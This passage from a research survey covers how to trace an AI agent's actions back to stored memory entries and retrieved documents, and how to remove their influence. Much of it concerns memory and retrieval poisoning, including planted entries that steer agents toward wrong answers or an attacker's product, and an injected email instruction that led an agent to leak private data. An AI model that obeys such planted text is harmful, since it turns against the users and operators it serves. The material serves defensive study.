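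The restored state may also contain some of the memory's influence. If the memory had already led the agent to alter a file, editing only the context leaves that change in place, and the replay measures a kind of direct effect. To capture the total effect, the investigator has to restart from before the agent first read the memory. An agent's earlier changes can affect its later results a good deal. In ChainSWE, a coding benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repository was first reset to a correct state, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

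### Documents that lead to the next search

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes a search agent that has to name the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returns a passage that identifies the governor as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party. The agent then searches for her name and finds a second passage with the answer. Once the second passage is in the context, deleting the first would probably have little direct effect on the answer, but without the first passage the agent wouldn't have known whom to look up.

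To find out how common such documents are, the researchers ran the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with up to four searches per question and ten results per search. They deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, from the search results without replacing it, and replayed the run from that step. The document's causal score combined three changes: how much worse the answer became, how many fewer relevant documents the next search found, and how many more turns the agent needed. They also gave each document a static score, which measured how much it improved a model's answer when the model saw only the question and that document.

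Across 23,322 deletions, the two scores had a rank correlation of −0.026, effectively zero. In 35.7% of cases, deleting the document hurt the run even though the document did not help by itself. When the researchers replaced the static score with two standard measures of search relevance, the figure was 27.2%, but this covers only the 41% of cases where the two measures agreed.

These documents may help by supplying names that the agent uses in later queries. Names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents, a ratio of 4.02. The researchers could not establish that the useful names came specifically from the documents in the 35.7%.

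That percentage is also weaker evidence than it appears. Only 3.3% of documents had a positive static score, and 36.9% of deletions hurt the run. As Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, 35.6% of documents would fall into this group even if the two scores were unrelated. On average, removing a document raised the answer's F1 score by about 0.02. Any change to the context can alter an agent's later steps, for better or worse, so some of these documents may not have contained anything the agent needed. Replacing a document with irrelevant text of the same length, a kind of placebo that Pakhomov and Nijkamp list among their controls, would help show how many.

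The near-zero correlation is still a reason not to judge a stored entry by reading it. A note that contains nothing hazardous may lead an agent to a hazardous document.

### Revealing a run one component at a time

Replaying every deletion is slow. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, trace an agent's action without letting the agent act again. They divide a recorded run into components, each of which is one observation or one action: a user's message, a retrieved memory, a tool's output, a passage of the agent's own reasoning. They then reveal the components to the model in their original order and measure how likely the recorded action $a$ has become after each one:

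$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}.$$

The gain $g_i$ is the score of component $i$. If the action's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60 when a retrieved memory appears, its score is $\log 12$, or about 2.5.

The second stage scores the sentences within the highest-scoring components. For a sentence $s$ in component $i$, the context $C_{\le i}$ contains everything up to the end of that component and nothing after it. The method adds two quantities:

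$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s),$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}).$$

Drop is a leave-one-out score, and Hold is a form of the sufficiency measure described earlier. When they are added, the term for the full context cancels:

$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s).$$

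The combined score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. Like necessity and sufficiency measured together, it identifies simple duplicates but can't distinguish A from D in the four-entry store. If we use success rates in place of probabilities, both entries score $\log(10/60)$.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs generated by Llama-3.1-70B, which they also used to compute the scores. In one run, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the top sentence in that message described earning $800. In another run, an agent leaked private data after reading an email, and the method picked out the instruction planted in the email.

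In a third case, influence passed through an intermediate step. A fitness coach recommended gentle exercise to a user who had earlier reported a knee injury. The coach's reply to that report, in which it switched to a safer plan, received the highest score. The user's report had prompted the reply, but each component's gain measures only what it adds to the text before it. To find the original cause, an investigator would have to score the reply as a separate action and see what led to it.

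Hit@1 measures how often the top-ranked sentence in a component was one that people had marked as responsible. It was 0.9375 for the combined score and 0.8125 for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These figures equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference may be only two components. When any of the top three sentences could count as a hit, the rate was 1.0 for the combined score and 0.9375 for the other two.

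The correct answers in this test were the sentences that all five human annotators marked as most likely to have contributed to the action. Nobody deleted these sentences and reran the agent to see whether its behaviour changed. Annotators probably choose sentences that seem to explain the action, which is closer to corroborative attribution than to contributive attribution. The researchers also designed the scenarios for seven of the eight runs, so the cause was probably easier to recognise than in ordinary use.

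Each component's credit also depends on the order in which the components appear. In the four-entry store, C gets all 50 points if A or B has already appeared. If C appears before both notes, the next of A or B to appear gets all 50. Shapley values average over all orders, whereas the gain $g_i$ uses only the order that occurred.

Qian and colleagues defend the original order because an agent's steps follow one another, and a memory that arrives after the agent has written its plan can't have caused the plan. This is a good argument for components from different steps, but it doesn't apply to entries that retrieval returns together, because their order in the context may reflect only how closely each one resembled the query.

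### Deleting from the context and deleting from the store

The agent in *Bridge Evidence* received nine results after a deletion instead of ten. If someone had deleted the document from the collection itself, the next-ranked result would have taken its place. In the notation used earlier, *context deletion* gives the output

$$f(q,\; R(q, M) \setminus \{m\}),$$

while *store deletion* runs retrieval again on the smaller store:

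$$f(q,\; R(q, M \setminus \{m\})).$$

Until now, the four-entry agent has retrieved all its entries for every task. Suppose instead that it retrieves only the top two. The results then depend on how retrieval ranks the entries:

| Ranking | Success rate before | Entry deleted | After context deletion | After store deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, A, B, D | 60% | A | 10% | 60% |
| C, D, A, B | 10% | D | 10% | 60% |

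In the first row, deleting A from the context leaves the agent with only C, and the gain disappears, so A scores 50 points. Deleting A from the store brings in B, which contains the same technical detail, so nothing changes and A scores 0. The second row is more worrying. D is only a formatting preference, but deleting it from the store frees a place in the context for A, and the agent acquires the skill.

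Context deletion is better for finding out what the agent drew on in a recorded run, because it changes only one thing. Store deletion is better for checking the effect of permanently deleting an entry, because it reproduces what the agent will face afterwards. In a long run, the investigator must also keep the entry out of every later retrieval. Without the entry, the agent may write different queries, which can bring in entries that played no part in the original run.

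### Entries that retrieval never returns

Deleting an entry from the store has no effect on a task if retrieval would not have returned the entry anyway. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express this by splitting the effect of a memory $m$ on a query $q$ into two factors:

$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \in R \mid q) \cdot U_R(m \mid q).$$

The first factor is the probability that retrieval returns the memory. The second is how much the outcome changes when the context contains the memory instead of the next-ranked entry. If the first factor is zero, the product is zero regardless of the second. The model then receives the same context whether or not the memory is in the store, so deleting the memory, however many times, cannot show how it would affect the outcome if the model read it.

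Suppose the four-entry store also contains E, a complete attack script whose wording doesn't resemble any of the test tasks. Retrieval never returns E during testing, so it scores zero, which means only that it did not contribute to the tests. A user who phrases a request differently may still bring E into the context, and the agent may then follow it.

Behnam and Wang measured how often retrieval misses necessary entries, using question sets with known evidence for each answer. On LongMemEval, with chat histories of about 490 turns, retrieval never returned 61 of the 113 necessary entries (54%). On LoCoMo, another set of long conversations, it missed 67% of 359. In Mem0, a memory system already in use, it missed 28% of 109. Retrieving more entries was impractical, since finding half of the missing entries in Mem0 meant retrieving 138 out of 291.

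Removing entries from the store at random didn't help much either, because it left the context unchanged 52.2% of the time. Behnam and Wang instead reserve a few of the context's six places for entries drawn at random from a pool, regardless of the query. They then compare the average outcome when an entry is present with the average when it is absent. With 90 tasks, two reserved places and a pool of 32 entries, each entry appears five or six times.

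Their method distinguished necessary from unnecessary entries with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for random deletion from the store. The two did about equally well on entries that retrieval nearly always returned, so the improvement came from entries it returned less often. An AUROC of 0.66 is still modest, perhaps because many questions needed several entries together. The agent answered about 20% of questions correctly when any necessary entry was missing from its context, and 73% when all were present.

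The pool was also deliberately chosen to include the entries relevant to the test questions. Pools chosen by three practical rules contained almost none of these entries. An operator who already suspects a particular entry can skip the pool, place the entry in the context, and see what the agent does with it.

On LoCoMo, averaging an entry's effect over many questions gave an AUROC of 0.58, while estimating it separately for each question gave 0.78. Most necessary entries mattered for only one question in thirty, so averaging diluted their effect. No method of combining the estimates across questions predicted well which entries would be useful on new questions (correlations were at most 0.10), so an entry that contributes nothing to the test tasks may still be essential for a new one.

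### Why retrieval logs can't settle credit

Logs from an agent's ordinary use may record which entries it retrieved for each task and whether it succeeded. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that regression on these logs, without new experiments, fails to estimate each entry's value under the most common design, in which the agent retrieves the same number of entries every time.

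The proof is easiest to follow for a store simpler than the running example, where each entry adds a fixed number of points to a baseline. Suppose the agent always retrieves two of four entries, and the log covers every possible pair. The following three sets of values, in percentage points, all fit the log equally well:

| | Baseline | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First set | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
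| Second set | 0 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| Third set | 20 | 5 | 5 | 25 | −5 |

All three sets predict a 50% success rate when the agent retrieves A and C and 20% when it retrieves A and D, and they agree on every other pair. But D is worthless according to the first set, useful according to the second and harmful according to the third. In general, if the agent always retrieves $k$ entries, adding $s$ points to every entry's score and subtracting $ks$ from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged. Collecting more data doesn't help distinguish the sets, because the agent retrieves exactly $k$ entries on each new task too.

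The theorem covers entries that interact as well as those whose effects add up. The log can still be useful. In the table, C is worth 20 points more than A in every set, so the ranking is clear even though the individual values are not. But an operator can't tell from the ranking alone whether deleting D would help. In this simple case, the operator could find out by running the agent with no entries, which would fix the baseline.

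If groups of up to $d$ entries can interact, the log must contain at least $d + 1$ different retrieval sizes to determine every effect. The four-entry store has a joint effect of A, B and C, so its log needs at least four sizes. Varying the size may not be enough, however. When Behnam varied the number of entries among three, five and eight on a pooled set of HotpotQA questions, the log determined the value of only 0.1% of the entries. For any given question, the top eight and top five both included the top three, so those three entries always appeared together.

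Behnam checked 14 memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that the logs were insufficient to determine any individual entry's value. His remedy, LEDGER, varies the number of entries retrieved and fills some places with relevant entries that the agent has retrieved least often. On the pooled HotpotQA questions, this raised the share of entries whose value could be determined from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on HotpotQA but rose by 2.7 on LoCoMo, where ordinary retrieval had missed most of the evidence.

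Even when the log determines an entry's value, that value can still be wrong, because retrieval chooses entries to suit the query. An entry retrieved mainly for easy tasks will appear alongside many successes whether or not it helped. Behnam's analysis checks whether the log has enough variation to separate the entries. His confidence intervals assume that the remaining noise is unrelated to which entries the agent retrieved, and he tested them on synthetic logs that satisfied this assumption. In a replay, the investigator chooses the entries and can hold the task fixed, which avoids both insufficient variation and bias from task difficulty.

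### A hundred thousand runs

Replay is expensive, however. Testing a store of 200 entries by deleting one at a time, on 50 tasks with 10 repeats each, takes

$$200 \times 50 \times 10 = 100{,}000$$

runs, plus 500 with the full store for comparison. At five minutes per run, that is almost a year of computing on one machine. Testing every pair of entries, which would be necessary to find duplicates like A and B, would take nearly ten million runs.

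Even the 100,000 runs would leave some uncertainty. With 500 runs per entry and a success rate of about 60%, the difference between the agent's success rates with and without an entry has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points. If none of the 200 entries had any effect, removing about nine of them would still appear to change the success rate by more than two standard errors, by chance. The investigator would have to retest the entries that stood out.

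Some of the runs are unnecessary, because deleting an entry that retrieval never returns during a task can't change that task. If the agent retrieves eight different entries per task across all its runs with the full store, testing only those entries takes 4,000 runs instead of 100,000. This shortcut may miss a rarely retrieved entry that doesn't appear in the full-store runs. It also doesn't show what the untested entries would do on different tasks.

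The investigator can also shorten each run. *Bridge Evidence* reuses the recorded steps before a deletion and replays only the rest, but still describes replay as far too resource-intensive to use while training a search system. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) shortens the run further by holding the earlier steps fixed, editing the context at a single decision and comparing samples of that decision. This avoids unrelated differences later in the run, but it can't measure how the changed decision affects the outcome.

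Using fewer repeats also saves computation. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting memories that change an agent's behaviour over time, runs three pairs of replays for each candidate memory and takes the majority result. Both runs in a pair start from the same saved state with the same random seed, but one uses the original memory and the other an altered version. Three pairs are enough for a memory that almost always changes what the agent does. If a memory's effect appeared in only 30% of pairs, and the pairs were independent, the majority vote would detect it 22% of the time.

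## Finding stored entries that caused harmful behaviour

When an agent misbehaves in ordinary use, nobody knows for certain which stored entries were responsible. Experimenters can therefore test a tracing method by planting harmful entries, then checking whether the method finds them and whether removing them stops the harm. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *MemAudit* on agents with memory stores. On certain requests, the planted entries made the agent do what an attacker wanted, which was to answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly in one task and to buy a particular product from a simulated online shop in the other.

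### Replaying the harm without one entry

MemAudit starts after the harm has happened, with the query $q^*$, the harmful output $y^*$ and the entries that retrieval returned. It removes each of these entries in turn, replays the query and measures how far the harm falls:

$$\text{Replay}(m_i) = h(q^*, y^*) - h\bigl(q^*, f(q^*, R(q^*, M \setminus \{m_i\}))\bigr).$$

The harm score $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. An entry's replay score is therefore 1 if removing the entry stops the harm and 0 if it doesn't. To explain several harmful outputs, MemAudit adds up the entry's scores across them.

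The formula describes deleting an entry from the store, and in the shopping task Tan and colleagues reran retrieval after each deletion. In question answering they had a log of the retrieved entries, so they could delete from the recorded context instead. In both versions, they compared the rerun with the recorded output rather than with unedited reruns. If an agent misbehaves in only 80% of unedited reruns, an irrelevant entry therefore has a one-in-five chance of getting a replay score of 1.

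The second score looks for entries that contradict their neighbours:

$$\text{Contra}(m_i) = \sum_{m_j \in N(m_i)} w_{ij}\,\text{sim}_{ij}.$$

Here $N(m_i)$ contains the entries closest in meaning to $m_i$, $\text{sim}_{ij}$ is the similarity of two entries, and $w_{ij}$ is how strongly they conflict, as scored by a small model trained to detect contradictions. Harmless entries on one subject should mostly agree, so a planted one should stand out. Suppose a planted entry has five harmless neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.8 and a conflict of 0.9. It scores 5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.6, while each neighbour scores 0.72 because it conflicts only with the planted entry.

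MemAudit rescales both scores, adds 0.6 times the first to 0.4 times the second, and deletes the entries with the highest totals. It scores all the harmful outputs before deleting anything, so an early deletion can't affect later scores.

With GPT-4o as the model, deleting the identified entries reduced attack success from 70% to 0% in question answering and from 83.3% to 0% in the shopping task. Deleting the same number of entries at random left it at 74% and 87.3%, and deleting the most frequently retrieved entries left it at 67% and 69.2%. The improvement therefore came from the choice of entries.

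### One weight out of six

Neither score was enough by itself. With GPT-4o, the replay score alone left attack success at 32% in question answering and 48.3% in the shopping task. The table shows the remaining attack success for each weight on the replay score, from 0 (contradiction score only) to 1 (replay score only).

| Task and model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
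| Questions, GPT-4o | 46% | 43% | 34% | 0% | 29% | 32% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 33% | 29% | 0% | 19% | 34% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 49% | 36% | 24% | 10% | 22% | 28% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 47.2% | 41% | 36% | 0% | 31% | 48.3% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 34% | 29% | 0% | 39% | 46.1% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 50% | 35% | 31% | 0% | 40% | 45.6% |

Combining the scores could plausibly help, because a planted entry with a duplicate may get a replay score of 0 and still contradict the harmless entries around it. But the size of the benefit at a weight of 0.6 is hard to explain. A small change in the weight usually changes a ranking only slightly, yet at 0.8 between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeed. The weight of 0.6 was also the best on the same tasks that produced the headline results, and Tan and colleagues report no test of it on held-out tasks. Operators with a different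 agent would have to choose a weight without knowing which entries were planted, so the results at 0.4 and 0.8 are probably a better guide to the results they would get.

The evidence is also limited to two tasks and three models, all from 2024. The question-answering figures are all whole percentages, and the attack rates before the audit are all multiples of ten, which would fit a test of ten questions repeated ten times.

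Tan and colleagues also measured the loss of useful memory only indirectly. In question answering, an attack counts as successful whenever the agent gets a targeted question wrong, so a 0% success rate means the agent could again answer those questions correctly. In the shopping task, it means only that the agent no longer bought the attacker's product. Neither figure measures how many harmless entries the audit deleted or how well the agent then performed on requests the attack had not targeted.

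### When a quarter of the entries are harmful

The audit also stopped working when the share of planted entries rose slightly. These are the rates of attack success after the audit:

| Task | Share planted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions | 25% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Questions | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Shopping | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
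| Shopping | 24% | 86.7% | 80% | 86.7% |
| Shopping | 63% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |

(For DeepSeek at 20%, this series of tests gives 0%, but the main results give 10%.) Before the audit, the rates were 70%, 50% and 70% in question answering and 80% to 83.3% in the shopping task, so the audit had almost no effect at a share of about a quarter.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, which hides planted entries from the replay score. The contradiction score also weakens, because planted entries agree with one another. In the example above, replacing three of the planted entry's five harmless neighbours with other planted entries lowers its score from 3.6 to 1.44, while a harmless entry with three planted neighbours scores 2.16. Planted and harmless entries contradict each other, so once planted entries are a local majority, the harmless ones score higher.

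This explains why the audit fails when many entries are planted, but not fully why the failure is so sudden. If retrieval picked five entries at random, the chance of getting at least two planted ones would rise only from 26% to 37% as their share went from 20% to 25%. Planted entries resemble the requests they target, so the true chance is probably higher at both levels, and retrieval should already have returned two or more of them often at 20%. A limit on the number of deletions could make the failure more sudden, because one surviving planted entry may be enough to keep the attack working. The experiments vary only the share of planted entries, so they can't separate these explanations.

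For heavily contaminated stores, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version or cleaning the whole store. An operator who restores an earlier version doesn't need to identify the harmful entries, but loses everything useful the agent has learned since.

### Hiding entries for one question

Yang and colleagues designed MeClear to find redundant entries. It treats the retrieved entries as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the correctness score $v(S)$ defined earlier. An entry with a negative Shapley value makes the agent's answers worse on average. If two false entries lower the score by $\Delta$ whether one or both are present, each has a Shapley value of $-\Delta/2$. With $r$ such entries, each has a value of $-\Delta/r$.

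MeClear estimates these values from 16 random orders and treats every entry with a value below −0.05 as a suspect. It removes the worst suspect from the context, then the worst two, and so on, running the agent after each step. It then chooses the removal that raises the score most while restoring a correct answer, and breaks ties by removing the fewest entries. If no removal restores a correct answer, it leaves the context unchanged.

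MeClear hides entries only while the agent answers one question and never changes the memory store, because an entry that misleads the agent on one question may be essential for another.

The tests used Kimi-k2.6 as the agent and 745 cases built from long conversations. In one case, the correct answer was that John was in Italy in December 2023, but two inserted entries placed the trip in January. A case counted as recovered only if the agent answered correctly in both trials after the removal.

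With a single false entry, leave-one-out recovered 87.2% of cases and MeClear 89.6%. With two false entries, when either alone was enough to cause harm, leave-one-out recovered 6.3% and MeClear 68.4%. When two entries did harm only in combination, MeClear recovered 91.8%. Judging by the overall rates, leave-one-out did about as well on these cases, as expected, because removing either entry breaks the combination.

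Across all cases, MeClear recovered 82.3%, compared with 56.8% for leave-one-out and 81.5% for ContextCite. The difference from ContextCite is within the margin of error. The improvement over leave-one-out seems to come from testing many combinations of entries, and it hardly matters whether the method then computes Shapley values or fits a linear model.

MeClear hid an average of 0.62 harmless entries per case and identified exactly the false entries in 47% of cases. ProxySPEX, a method that models interactions between pairs, hid fewer harmless entries (0.41) and identified exactly the false ones more often (54.2%), but recovered only 77.3% of cases. Hidden entries stay in the store, so hiding a harmless one by mistake deprives the agent of useful context for one answer, whereas permanently deleting it would lose that information for every later task.

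The false entries in these tests were unusually effective. Yang and colleagues generated 7,986 candidate insertions, of which only 1,178 (15%) reliably had the intended effect on the agent's answers. MeClear also needs a way to grade each answer, but an operator who already knew the correct answer usually wouldn't need to ask the agent. This is less of a problem for harmful actions, which an operator can often recognise without knowing what the agent should have done instead.

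### A wrong answer among millions of documents

An investigator can rerun an agent five times, leaving out a different one of five retrieved entries each time, but can't do this for every document in a large collection. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, present RAGOrigin, a method that first narrows the search, starting from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and takes the documents in groups of five. The model answers the question from each group alone, and the search stops once half of the groups tested so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first group reproduces it and the second doesn't, the search ends after ten documents. This step also catches planted documents that ranked just too low to be retrieved for the original answer but would have moved up after a deletion.

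Each remaining document then gets three scores:

1. its similarity to the question, as the search system measures it;
2. the average log-probability of the question's tokens when a small model reads the document first;
3. the average log-probability of the wrong answer's tokens when the small model reads only that document and the question.

RAGOrigin puts each document's three scores on a common scale and averages them. A clustering algorithm then splits the documents into two groups by their averages, and the method classifies the higher-scoring group as responsible for the output. Only the third score concerns the answer. It measures whether a document is sufficient on its own to produce that answer, so it should fail when the model has to combine two planted documents.

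Zhang and colleagues planted five documents per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million, using nine kinds of attack. Some attacks were meant to produce a specific wrong answer, and others to make the system refuse to answer. The attacks succeeded on 69% to 100% of the targeted questions before any deletion, and on at most 1% after the system deleted the documents that RAGOrigin identified as responsible. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per wrong answer on a machine with eight graphics processors.

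Few harmless documents were lost, since at most 3% of those examined were wrongly blamed. That figure doesn't measure how their absence affects other questions, but the examined documents are a tiny part of the collection, so most questions would be unaffected.

An earlier method, RAGForensics, asks a language model to pick out the planted documents. It did well against attacks meant to produce a specific answer. For the four attacks meant to produce a refusal, it missed 61% to 80% of the planted documents in one collection, apparently because instructions in those documents misled the model judging them. Auditing a memory store by having a model read it carries the same risk.

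RAGOrigin's clustering step always produces a higher-scoring group, so the method always identifies some documents as responsible. If a wrong answer came from the model's training, RAGOrigin would still select the documents that best matched the question and the answer. Zhang and colleagues consider only errors caused by an attack, and treat determining whether an attack occurred as a separate step.

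### Fading suspicious entries without tracing them

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, a method meant to repair a store without tracing any particular harm. DREAM gives every entry a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the entry's similarity to a query by that weight. Lowering the weight makes retrieval less likely to return the entry, but the text stays in the store.

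To decide which weights to lower, DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's vector and sums three measures of how stable the vector is. It treats entries whose total is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average as suspicious and reduces their weights over repeated rounds. Entries build up protection against this reduction if they were in the context when the agent succeeded at earlier tasks.

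The three measures contain less information than their names suggest. The first, "geometric stability", is the cosine similarity between the original vector and the noisy one. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, this similarity depends on average only on the vector's length. The second measure also depends on how close the noisy vector is to the average of all entries. The third, "semantic coherence", is a fixed function of the first. DREAM therefore detects vectors that are short or close to the average. Planted entries may well have such vectors, but the test doesn't take into account what an entry led the agent to do.

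The reported results are still strong. On a medical-records agent running GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM cut attack success from 90.7% to 1.6% under the attack that Tan and colleagues also used, and accuracy on harmless requests rose from 69.5% to 77.0%. Under a different attack, success fell from 100% to 2.1% and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 85.0%. Accuracy is the only measure of lost memory. On general-knowledge questions with a different search system, DREAM's accuracy was 36.5%, slightly above the undefended agent's 34.4% but below the 42.5% to 50.5% of four other defences.

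The results also depend on DREAM's settings in ways that are hard to reconcile with its explanation. On the medical agent, attack success was 2% with base decay rates from 0.4 to 0.6, 99% with rates of 0.7 and 0.8, and below 1% with a rate of 0.9. On the general-knowledge questions, attack success was 0% even with the decay rate set to zero, when no entry loses weight. Removing the third measure raised attack success on the medical agent to 77%, but removing the first as well brought it back to 2%. These results suggest that something other than the forgetting mechanism accounts for part of the effect.

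### When the agent wrote the entries in good faith

Every method above looks for entries that someone inserted to cause harm. In the four-entry store, the agent wrote all the entries itself while working on its tasks, and A, B and C are accurate and useful. An operator who wants to remove the skill that A, B and C provide can't rely on most of the signals that expose planted entries.

The contradiction score fails first, because accurate notes on the same subject agree with one another, so A, B and C would all score close to zero. The score could even flag the wrong entry. If an agent records a method, finds that it is dangerous and writes a correction, the correction may contradict several older notes and get the highest score in the store.

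That leaves MemAudit with only its replay score, which misses A and B, as any leave-one-out score does. Even in experiments with planted entries, 28% to 48% of attacks still succeeded when MemAudit used the replay score alone.

DREAM would probably make the problem worse. Its noise test gives no basis for singling out entries that the agent wrote in the same way as all the others. It also protects entries associated with success, and the entries behind a capability gain help the agent succeed. DREAM would therefore strengthen them unless the operator counts success at hazardous tasks as failure.

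RAGOrigin's third score would not help either, because no single entry in the four-entry store is sufficient.

MeClear relies least on signs of an attack, because it judges entries by their effect on the agent's answers. For a hazardous skill, the operator would reverse the scoring and look for entries that raise the success rate. A, B and C would then all have clearly positive Shapley values, and D would not. Yang and colleagues' false entries are also the closest to honest mistakes in these experiments, since an agent could easily get a date wrong in a paraphrased note. But Yang and colleagues kept only the insertions that reliably changed the answer. An agent's real mistakes and skills may have smaller effects, each spread over many more entries.

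An operator who doesn't know which entries are harmful can't calculate what share of them a method has found. The only available test is to delete the suspected entries, rerun the agent and compare its success on hazardous tasks with its success on harmless ones. If an entry supports both kinds of task, no method can label it simply as harmful or harmless, and the operator has to decide how much useful ability to give up. Hiding the entry only during hazardous tasks would avoid that loss, but the operator would have to recognise every hazardous request in advance.

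An operator can also search dated copies of the store. If the agent wrote 200 entries one after another and the skill has persisted since it first appeared, testing the copy from the halfway point shows which half of the history contains the entry that completed the skill. Repeating this finds the entry in at most eight tests, although each test takes many runs because success rates are noisy. That entry may not be the one to delete. If the skill needs entries A, B and C, written in that order, the search ends at C, and the operator still has to discover that the hazardous detail is in A and B.

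## What remains after a stored entry is deleted

Suppose the operator finds that A and B contain the hazardous detail and deletes both from the store. The agent can't retrieve either note again, but it may already have read them dozens of times, and whatever it wrote at those times remains. Deletion removes only the text itself, so the agent may not have *forgotten* it. Forgetting, in the strict sense used here, puts the agent in the state it would be in if it had never read the text.

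The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that memory systems most often lower the weight of old entries, as DREAM does, so the right query can still retrieve them. Some systems let a user delete an entry but keep the summaries that the agent derived from it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) lists how to update such derived entries reliably as an open question.

### Where the influence survives

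The most obvious things that remain after deletion are duplicates and summaries. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write the usual summaries and facts. The model's text included 60 of the secrets word for word. After the original messages had been securely erased, someone with all the files and current encryption keys could still recover 67 secrets, 60 from those copies and seven from weaker traces such as a mention of the topic.

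Saved procedures and code can also remain after their source is deleted. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted source entries from six existing memory systems and checked everything derived from those entries, including cached results and reusable procedures. Between 70% and 90% of the affected material remained available to the agent. A routine that the agent wrote after reading note A may contain the technical detail as a constant, with nothing in its description to connect it to A.

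Plans and pending actions matter because the agent can carry them out without checking the store again. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted a memory record mid-session and then gave the agent a task that called for the deleted information. In one of their three test suites, 98% of the leaks came through the parts of a tool call that determine where an action goes, such as the recipient.

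Some of an entry's influence lies outside the store. If the agent sent the detail to another agent, that agent may have saved it. If developers later trained the model on its own successful runs, the detail may also be in the weights. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a model trained on tool-use records and found that both the store and the weights had to be repaired. Repairing only the store stopped the agent from using outdated entries, but the model still reproduced most of the deleted material from its weights. Repairing only the weights left 83% of actions dependent on outdated entries.

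Even the deleted text may survive on disk. Ameur and colleagues found that Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history file. An agent that can read its own disk might find the text there.

### Replaying from the step where the agent read the entry

Yao and colleagues treat a run as a sequence of states. Let $R_t$ be everything the running agent holds after step $t$: its context, its unfinished plans and the model's cached calculations. Let $o_t$ be the new text that arrives at step $t$. Then

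$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $F$ is the model together with its software, with the random draws held fixed. To forget an item exactly, the agent must end in the same state as a twin that received all the same text except that item. Take a run of five steps:

1. The agent reads the task.
2. It inspects the simulated system.
3. It retrieves note A.
4. It writes a plan.
5. It carries out the plan and saves a summary.

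The paper's first lemma is that everything before step 3 is the same for the agent and its twin. They started in the same state and received the same text, so steps 1 and 2 need no repair.

The second lemma concerns the remaining steps. Each step reads the whole state left by the one before, so the plan may depend on A and the summary may depend on the plan, even if neither mentions A. Unless someone can show which parts of the state a step used, only the results of steps 1 and 2 can be certified free of A's influence. The summary might still be independent of A, but an attribution score near zero wouldn't prove it.

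The safe repair is therefore to restore the state after step 2, run step 3 without A, and redo steps 4 and 5. If the run has $T$ steps and the item arrived at step $\tau$, this takes

$$T - \tau + 1 = 5 - 3 + 1 = 3$$

steps, compared with five for starting again. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can guarantee fewer. In the worst case none of the three corrected states exists yet, and computing each one requires the one before it.

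This is a form of context deletion. If retrieval ran again at step 3, it could return B instead of A, and the agent would probably write much the same plan, because it would still have the skill even after completely forgetting A.

### What replay costs and how well it works

The experiments ran 280 scripted sessions with Llama-3.1-8B. In each session the agent received a piece of information, used it in an answer and usually in a summary or plan, and then had to forget it. The table gives the share of sessions across the three test suites in which the information reappeared, and the average number of tokens the method had to reprocess.

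| Method | Sessions with a leak | Tokens recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No forgetting | 86–100% | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 55 |
| Remove the source text, keep what the agent derived | 39–94% | 200 |
| Restart from the beginning | 0% | 1,235 |
| Replay from the point of entry | 0% | 133 |

Deleting the record made no difference, because the information was still in the session's context. Telling the agent to forget the information seemed to help, but when the researchers asked the same agent six different questions, at least one always drew it out. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget often revealed the information.

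The ninefold reduction in tokens compared with a restart somewhat overstates replay's advantage, because a restart that reuses cached calculations for unchanged text needed only 202 tokens. Replay's remaining advantage came from knowing which later steps were unrelated to the information, and the researchers had written the sessions so that half of the later steps were unrelated. Without such steps, the two methods use the same number of tokens.

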